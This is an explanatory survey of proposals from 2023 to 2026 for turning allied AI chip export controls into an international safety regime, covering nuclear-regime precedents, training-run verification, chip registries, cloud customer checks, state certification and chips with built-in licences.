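# Proposals to turn allied AI chip export controls into an international safety regime, 2023–2026

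## The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 and the older regimes the proposals borrow from

AI chips are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a government licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking machines. Such rules, called export controls, ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. They can limit the supply of AI chips because firms in a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, carry out the steps of chip production that are hardest to replace. From 2023 on, researchers, think tanks and some heads of AI companies published plans to use this hold over supply to make AI development safer. Under these plans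 a state or company could buy AI chips only if it followed shared safety rules, and an outside party would check that it did.

### Why the plans start from chips

Frontier AI systems are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers create them in training runs, in which a model processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts itself as it goes. The computing power this takes is called compute. Researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

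*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, makes the general case for governing AI through compute. It reports that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. Computing power per dollar took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. A large training cluster now links tens of thousands of chips, and 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Developers pay for this because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. These laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

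A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which rules apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations. A company training a model with more compute than that had to notify the US government and share the results of its safety tests. The order also required reports on any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Running at that speed without interruption, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can state the planned compute before training starts, whereas, as Belfield points out, people often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time. Sastry and colleagues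 also warn of specialised models that need little compute and could still be dangerous.

The argument for governing AI through chips rests on four properties. Large-scale compute is detectable, since a big data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs its own power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. Data, algorithms and skilled people each lack at least some of these properties.

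The properties apply less reliably to activity inside a data centre than to the building itself. Satellite images may show a data centre without revealing whether it is used to train AI, and Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial facility. Compute controls also restrict development much more than use. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, but a thief who has copied a finished model can run it on far fewer. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules to apply during training, when the need for chips is greatest.

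### Who holds the chokepoints

Nvidia, a US company that designs AI chips, had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processor design, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. In 2020 it held roughly 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the "10-nanometre" generation and finer (the smaller the number, the more advanced the process), and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

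Memory and materials get less attention. AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this memory as critical for AI. SK Hynix of South Korea is a leading maker. Japan is the key country for materials. Its suppliers dominate the market for high-end photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern in lithography, Che Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Japan is also home to Tokyo Electron, a major maker of chipmaking machines.

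Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good (one with both civilian and military uses) on the nuclear suppliers' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. By that measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. But the comparison describes the market in 2024, and a buyer shut out of a market has a strong incentive to build a new supplier.

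### What the United States did in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule that put advanced chips, and computers containing them, on the control list for China. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, one of the technical tests was whether a chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. This ability matters when thousands of chips have to train one model together. The rule also required a licence for a wide range of goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.

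The second part aimed to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. It covered tools and parts for any factory in China that produced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory beyond stated limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), licence applications for Chinese-owned factories would face a "presumption of denial", in practice close to a ban, while officials would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help with production at the most advanced plants.

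Much of this trade takes place outside the United States, so the Bureau used foreign direct product rules to control it. These rules bring a foreign-made item under US law if the seller knows it is going to China and the item is either the direct product of certain American technology or software or made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product. A Taiwanese factory that makes a controlled chip with American tools therefore needs a US licence to send it to a Chinese customer. The rules could reach nearly all finished chips because, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey from the American Society of International Law, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. They were less effective for chipmaking machines, since Dutch and Japanese companies could in principle develop equipment without American technology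 and sell it to China without a US licence.

The rule's declared purpose was military and strategic. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military planning, autonomous weapons systems and the surveillance of its citizens. A few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), which covers the later American rules as well, also describes the aims as sustaining the American lead and slowing China's development of rival capabilities. None of these reasons concerns the danger that an AI system might escape its developer's control, or that an American company might train one carelessly. The new chip licences depended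 on where buyers were and how they would use the chips, and the rule did not require buyers in friendly countries to report how they tested their models.

China read the controls as an attempt to hold it back. It called them "sci-tech hegemony" and in December 2022 opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization. Some American critics worried that cutting China off would speed up its effort to build its own chip industry and so use up the leverage. Sastry and colleagues also record the reply that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022, though the controls could still speed up that work. Trading access to chips for good conduct can work only for as long as China wants foreign chips badly enough to accept conditions.

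### The agreement of January 2023

The United States acted alone at first, then sought partners. Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks in late January 2023, but the White House spokesman John Kirby declined to say whether there was a deal (Fortune, 2023). *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023), in the *New York Times*, cited people familiar with the matter who said both countries had agreed to bar some shipments of their most advanced machinery. Officials preferred the word "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which described two main terms based on sources with knowledge of the talks. The Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and they would stop their companies from "backfilling", or replacing the American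 machines that China could no longer buy. In 2019 the two countries together had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines.

Each government then acted under its own law. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the Dutch trade minister announced controls on deep ultraviolet lithography, the generation before ASML's most advanced machines, in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. From July, Japan required a licence to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to any destination. Neither government named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to lower the risk of retaliation. The three governments had no joint text, no common licensing office and no procedure for admitting a fourth country. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines, country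 by country, how much further allied governments could go under their existing laws.

### The older regimes

People who wanted something more durable than an unpublished understanding looked mostly to the rules on nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is open to every state, but on unequal terms. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the state is keeping its commitments. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate on disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years and seek consensus, while the IAEA's Board of Governors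 can decide by vote and can report a state that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they kept their freedom to build weapons, but the treaty forbids its members to supply specialised nuclear goods to such states unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of exporting states that agree on what nuclear goods to sell and on what terms. Seven governments founded it in 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). It now has 48 participants, including Russia and, since 2004, China. Participants consider whether a candidate can supply the listed goods, has working export controls, follows the group's guidelines and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty (NSG, *Participants*).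 These are factors rather than a formal test, and admission requires the consent of all existing participants (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Changes to the guidelines also need consensus, but each government issues its own licences, and nobody inspects whether it applies the guidelines correctly. States outside the group can buy from participants. A state without nuclear weapons may receive nuclear material and specialised equipment, such as reactor parts, if it places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, promises not to use the goods for explosives, guards them properly and imposes the same conditions on anyone it resells to. Equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel is the most sensitive and carries further conditions, such as an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The NSG stresses that participants face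 these conditions too when they import.

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Western embargo body of the Cold War. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia, and new members needed the agreement of existing ones. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any government could block another's request to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The embargoed states received only what the members jointly chose to allow, and for most of COCOM's life they could not open general trade by meeting a set of conditions. COCOM closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods and has 42 participants, including Russia but not China. It also admits states and changes its control lists by consensus, but no participant can veto another's sale. Each government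 makes its own licensing decisions, so states outside the arrangement face no common embargo and have no promise of supply.

Requiring consensus has considerably weakened these groups. In a chip regime built through Wassenaar, Russia could have blocked every new listing. NSG participants have never agreed on whether to admit India, although in 2008, on American initiative, they exempted it from the requirement for full safeguards. Russia has claimed disputed exceptions to supply India, and China has done the same to supply Pakistan. Reitmann adds that participants share less information about refused exports as relations among them worsen, which makes it easier for a buyer to try one supplier after another. The NSG shows that rivals can belong to the same supplier group, but also that a powerful participant can bend the group's rules for a favoured customer.

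Among these precedents, the controls of 2022 and 2023 most closely resemble COCOM. A Chinese company cannot earn a licence for the best chips by opening its data centres to inspectors or submitting its models to tests, because the refusal does not depend on how it develops AI. The nuclear arrangements also restrict sales, but a state that accepts inspection can buy. To become a safety regime, a denial regime would need at least a standard for AI development that also bound the suppliers' own companies, an inspector trusted by both buyers and sellers, and a promise to sell chips to those who met the standard. The promise would be hardest for governments that imposed the controls to stay ahead, because they would have to decide whether to sell to China if it complied.

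## 2023: chip registries, customer checks and certified jurisdictions

The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. The two projects differ in their code and data, which outsiders cannot see, so a government that fears the harmful project may ban the chips altogether. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, regarded the American export rule of October 2022 as an early sign of this and proposed a way for outsiders to check what a developer had trained. He suggested that governments might be able to avoid or reverse such bans if Washington and Beijing agreed on permitted uses for the chips and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them.

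His paper appeared in March 2023. By the end of October, other researchers had published designs for a register of chip owners, for identity checks on companies that rent chips, and for an international body that would certify national regulators.

### Checking what a developer has trained

In Shavit's scheme, an inspector checks whether a developer has broken a rule on large training runs. The inspector may be a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. The rule might cap compute, forbid certain training data (such as code for breaking into computers), or forbid training a model past an agreed score on a test of dangerous skills. Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat if it expects to get away with it, and that it may have help from a government's hackers.

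The evidence comes from the chips' firmware, their built-in control software. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, among many chips. The firmware would pause each chip at random moments and copy that chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short code that in practice only those exact weights can produce, and save it where the owner cannot change it. The owner cannot predict these moments, so it cannot swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The inspector would later read the hash, while the weights stay with the owner.

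Inspectors would then examine a random sample from a list of the developer's chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit wants the chips inspected in person because an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's electronic protections, but most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector can find.

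An inspector can't learn anything about the training run from a hash alone, so the developer must match it with a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in order and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would repeat a few stretches between saved copies and check whether each result came close to the recorded one. Small hardware differences rule out an exact match. The two sides would do this on a computer cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed the test and whether the run obeyed the rule, but would not see the data or the weights.

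Proving that a transcript is genuine is the least finished part, and Shavit left a secure and efficient proof as an open problem. He adapted the test from Proof-of-Learning, a method for showing who trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. His problem is harder, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may spend more on a forgery than on the original run. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. This does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and produces much of its training data as it goes. Frontier developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

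How many chips inspectors must examine depends on the size of the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want to catch a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. To finish in 30 days, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with a probability *q* of about 3.6 per cent. To find at least one such chip with probability *p*, inspectors must check this many chips:

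*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check just over 60 chips a month, or some 770 a year by Shavit's figures. Spreading the run over more months and fewer chips hardly helps a company trying to hide it, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. But detecting a run the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require 24,300 checks a year at the same company, so the method suits only the largest runs. Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could cover the whole world. This assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

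The guarantee behind these figures covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, unless inspectors set their own trigger lower, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit cannot prove a violation. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some owners use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI work. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and the guarantee would then cover only the chips that an owner opens to monitoring.

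The framework has no founding members. Companies could begin on their own by publishing hashes of their transcripts, and governments could practise inspections at home before they inspected one another. Shavit treats China as a possible partner that would accept inspection and might regain access to chips in return. However, participation depends on each country's consent, and no rule obliges a supplier to sell to a country that passes inspection.

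### Knowing where the chips are

Random inspection works only if the inspector has a full list of chips to draw from. Shavit proposed starting the list at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. Governments would count the chips as they left the factory and record every later change of owner. A record of each AI chip's owner and location, from factory to disposal, is called a chip registry.

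Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald gave the registry a more immediate purpose, countering smuggling, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand, but thought an organised effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. In a longer report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggests that shell companies could each buy about a hundred chips a year from distributors in countries such as Malaysia or India. Smugglers could also set up a small but real cloud company in South-East Asia, order thousands of chips directly from Nvidia or a server maker, keep a fifth for show and ship the rest to China. IAPS estimated that such cloud companies would yield 14,000 chips in 2025, but its range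 ran from 900 to 210,000, so the estimate shows little more than that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

Fist and Grunewald observed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They wanted it to make reporting to a chip registry a condition of export licences, which it would normally grant. The registry would list each exported chip's identity number and owner, and record when someone resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks the Bureau would pick identity numbers at random and notify the chips' owners. In the cheapest version, each of these owners would post the chip to one of 30 American trade offices around the world. An inspector would scan its number, look for tampering with a high-resolution camera and check the package's receipts to confirm that it had come from the right place. The deadline would leave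 an owner little chance of bringing a chip back from China in time. If the chip did not arrive or failed the inspection, the Bureau could visit the owner, investigate earlier owners or temporarily bar the company from further purchases.

A simple example shows why a small sample can be enough. If 2 per cent of a buyer's chips are missing, a single random check has a 98 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that 150 checks in a row all do so is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent. So 150 checks find at least one gap with a probability of about 95 per cent:

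1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. The same 150 checks can detect a 2 per cent loss from a fleet of 10,000 chips or 100,000, but that loss is 200 chips in the smaller fleet and 2,000 in the larger. Detecting the loss of 200 chips from the larger fleet, or 0.2 per cent, takes about 1,500 checks. Fist and Grunewald therefore set the number of missing chips that would matter at 10,000, roughly enough for a large training cluster. They estimated that the world held a million exported controlled chips. A loss of 10,000 is 1 per cent of that, and 229 checks would detect it with 90 per cent probability. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, or about 5,000 if ten million chips are in circulation.

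The arithmetic assumes that the registry is complete, because inspectors cannot select an unregistered chip. It also assumes that owners cannot predict which chips the Bureau will choose, and that every check on a missing chip reveals that it is missing. However, an owner might borrow a chip or present a fake. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a later analysis from a British research institute, smugglers can pass audits by showing inspectors replica servers that do not work. Reading each chip's number electronically is a better defence against this than counting servers by eye. The formula also treats the checks as independent, which is accurate enough for a large fleet. In a small fleet, inspectors are slightly more likely to find a missing chip than the formula predicts, because they need not check the same chip twice. A failed check does not prove smuggling, because a lost chip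 or a clerical error looks the same until someone investigates.

Fist and Grunewald put the cost at about 11 million dollars a year. By their estimate, about 100 of every 2,000 chips in a data centre fail and need replacing each year, and inspectors would call in only one, so the disruption would be small. Grunewald later suggested in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers should pay accredited private auditors for on-site inspections, which would spare the Bureau's small staff the work.

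Later figures support the fear of large-scale smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports an estimate by the same researchers that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, counted allegations of diverted or missing chips equal in computing power to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations. In the spring of 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

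The United States would start the registry alone, under its own export law. It would then encourage nine other governments, including India, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, to check chip buyers in their own territory, perhaps in return for better trade terms. The 2023 registry was meant to support the existing policy of denying chips to China, but later authors made the same kind of registry the first phase of a treaty.

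### Customers who rent computing power

A registry can show that a chip is where it should be even while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The American rules of 2023 left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips through the cloud. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government apply know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Similar rules already require banks to establish who their clients are and to report suspicious ones.

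The duty would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, a level only a handful of projects had reached. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total compute from the bill. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 23 days. Chips in a real training run do not run at full speed throughout, so a total calculated this way is an upper limit. The provider would set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly to account for better algorithms.

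Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof that the company exists, the names of its directors and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it. The provider would keep most of this in its own files and report a customer to the government only if it fitted a "high-risk" profile. The signs might include strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day required. Another would be appearing on the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that face special licensing rules. The provider would not look at the customer's code or data. This would protect trade secrets, but the provider would largely have to take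 the customer's word about the purpose of a project.

Banking shows how reporting rules can fail. From 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers then began to split their payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim proposed letting cloud companies compare customer information, although American competition law may limit this. They also expected the technology to discourage splitting, because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections over scattered groups of chips.

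The scheme would begin in the United States, whose companies dominated the cloud market. The US government would then approach other countries with many data centres, especially Japan and the countries of Europe, a region with about a quarter of the world's total. Egan and Heim also considered how to win over Britain, Canada and Australia. They eventually wanted an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force sets standards, its members write them into national law, and it publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Members then treat clients from those countries with extra caution. Egan and Heim preferred persuasion but noted that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that refused to take part.

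Chinese companies could still rent from American providers. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban because it would take business from those providers and push their Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US government could not observe. Renting also gives the supplier more control than selling, since a provider can end a customer's access at any time but cannot recall an exported chip. Only companies on the Entity List would need a licence to exceed the threshold.

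The checks described so far concern who the customer is, so a developer that is careless about safety would pass if it were based in an acceptable place. Egan and Heim point out that the same checks could enforce safety rules if the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory. They also cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who wanted the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that accepted minimum standards. His proposal would require someone to write those standards and judge which buyers met them.

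### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, had given that job to a new International AI Organization two months earlier. The organization would certify states, and national regulators would supervise companies. The idea comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. Its member states enforce the standards. If American officials find that a country's supervision falls short, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

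For AI, governments would first set up national regulators and agree on minimum standards. The new organisation would then check whether each state had written the standards into law and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified state would require a licence to train and release models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, to run a company that trains such models, or to operate a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. (The compute threshold is a hundredth of the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.) Data-centre operators would have to account for every AI chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. Each state would thus keep a chip registry and check customers at home, and the international organisation might also track chips across borders.

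Trade is the incentive to become certified. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and they would refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to it. In the weaker version, each government decides for itself whether to adopt these bans. In the stronger version, certification requires them, so a state that kept up the banned trade could lose its own certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under the stronger version, punishment would happen by default. However, such an agreement is harder to start, and if one of the largest markets left, other members might also drop the bans.

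This is the first of the 2023 designs with a full rule of conditional access, under which a state or company may buy AI chips only if it meets stated safety or security conditions. The design includes a safety standard, a body that judges who meets it, and a requirement that sellers refuse those who do not. Shavit had designed the checks but had not made sales depend on them, while the American chip controls restricted sales based on nationality and military risk. The United States would also need a certificate, so the standard would apply to suppliers as well as buyers.

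The ban on exports looks much easier to apply than the ban on imports. A customs officer can recognise a shipment of chips but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also expect challenges under world trade law, which allows restrictions for safety or national security but may require a government to show that no milder measure would work. They think bans that follow an internationally agreed standard would probably survive such challenges.

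As evidence that certification works, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously in that time, so certification can explain only part of the fall. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but compliance does not measure how much money laundering stopped. Moreover, the great powers all want safe air travel, whereas in AI they are rivals and might use inspections to learn each other's secrets. Partly because of this danger, Trager and colleagues keep international inspectors out of the leading companies unless the home state invites them.

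The proposal includes two routes to membership. A global summit would start negotiations, and states would have six months to agree on the organisation's structure. At the same time, a smaller group of aligned states could begin by itself and admit others later. A small group would move faster and share information more freely, but states outside it would have less reason to regard its rules as legitimate. The governing board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. It would also include countries without such industries. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would lower the cost of joining.

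China could qualify for certification. Trager and colleagues expect both China and the United States to build capable regulators, and Chinese officials would supervise Chinese companies. But they describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because suppliers already had other reasons for their export controls. The scheme also excludes military AI, so a supplier worried about weapons would still have grounds to refuse. China could therefore meet every safety standard and gain access to foreign markets for its AI products, but still be unable to buy the chips.

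## January 2024 onward: chips with built-in limits as a condition of export

An exported chip keeps working even if the buyer breaks the terms of the sale. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed "governable" AI chips, with built-in features that report or limit how their owners use them. It proposed using these features first to enforce American export controls and later to enforce international agreements on AI development.

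### From licence to shutdown

The central part is a security module, a protected component on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks the chip's firmware each time the chip starts. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a secret private key, and the module confirms the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to produce signatures. The chip will not start with altered firmware or with an old version that has a known flaw. Much of this technology already exists. iPhones use similar checks to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

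The module can also provide remote attestation. The chip signs a statement about itself, such as which firmware it runs, with its own private key, so that someone far away can confirm the statement is genuine. In CNAS's proposal, a developer could use this to prove how much computation a training run took, or which data it used, without handing over the data. The owner can still decline to provide the statement, so a regulator needs some way to deter refusal.

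An offline licence gives the regulator that power. It is a signed, expiring code without which a chip stops working or slows down, and the chip needs no internet connection to use it. The most detailed early design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. The regulator may also ask who owns them, where they are and what they are for.
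2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file carries its own identity number, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
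4. The chip stores the licence number, so that the same licence cannot work twice, and runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If there is none, it does no further computation until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six and a half days. Short licences let a regulator stop a chip sooner but create more administrative work. Owners might also save up licences to keep their chips running after a regulator refuses new ones, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that the old licences are spent before issuing more. Memory also limits how short licences can be, because a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that nobody can reset. If each licence permanently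 used up one bit, a hundred licences of this size would cover less than two years of continuous running, so each would have to last longer.

Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs, not what it computes. A licence based on them therefore permits a dangerous AI model as well as a weather model, and the regulator has to judge the chip's owner instead. An expired licence could also slow the chip rather than stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research institute RAND in which expiry would cut the chip to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

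### Who signs the licences

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. CNAS proposes that the manufacturer or a regulator issue the licence. Petrie advises against letting manufacturers decide, because they may not want the bad publicity of refusing customers, though their servers could deliver licences approved by a regulator. His design is meant to support American export controls. If the Bureau of Industry and Security held the only key, the United States could stop every licensed chip in the world by issuing no more licences, whatever the buyers had agreed with other governments. The United States would then have a more powerful export control, and other countries would have no say in its use.

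Several governments could instead hold a key each. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from more than one regulator, perhaps two-thirds of them, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals a key. The number of signatures also determines who has power over whom. If *n* governments hold keys and a chip needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it by refusing to sign. With five governments, the possibilities include:

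| Signatures a chip needs | Governments that must refuse to stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One government can keep a chip running |
| 3 | 3 | The majority decides |
| 5 | 1 | Any government can stop any chip |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers the arrangement in the first row, in which a licence from any one of a group of major states would be enough to keep a chip running. A state in that group would not have to fear that its rivals might shut down its data centres, but it could also keep licensing its own chips after breaking the agreement. Giving other governments the power to stop those chips would let them respond to a breach, but they could also use that power against a state that had complied.

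In Petrie's firmware version, a multilateral system would need shared control of firmware updates as well as the licence key. The firmware contains the regulator's public key and is signed by the manufacturer. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key could therefore install new firmware that names a different regulator or none. Since Nvidia is an American company, the US government might keep final control even if five governments signed every licence.

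### Market access as the reward

Chip companies have little reason to add features that restrict their own customers. CNAS proposed to give them a reason through "advance export market commitments". The idea comes from vaccines, where governments have guaranteed a market for products not yet developed. The Commerce Department would promise lighter export rules for chips with a specified set of security features. It might agree not to extend controls to more countries, or it might restrict particular users instead of whole countries. It might also relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The government would spend no money, because the companies' reward would be sales that the controls would otherwise prevent.

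This policy is known as conditional export controls. The fullest plan is Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It would amend a January 2025 rule that the US government later withdrew. That rule let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Burga would lower the limit to 200 in less trusted destinations, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. Ten shell companies could then together import 2,000 uncertified chips a year instead of 17,000.

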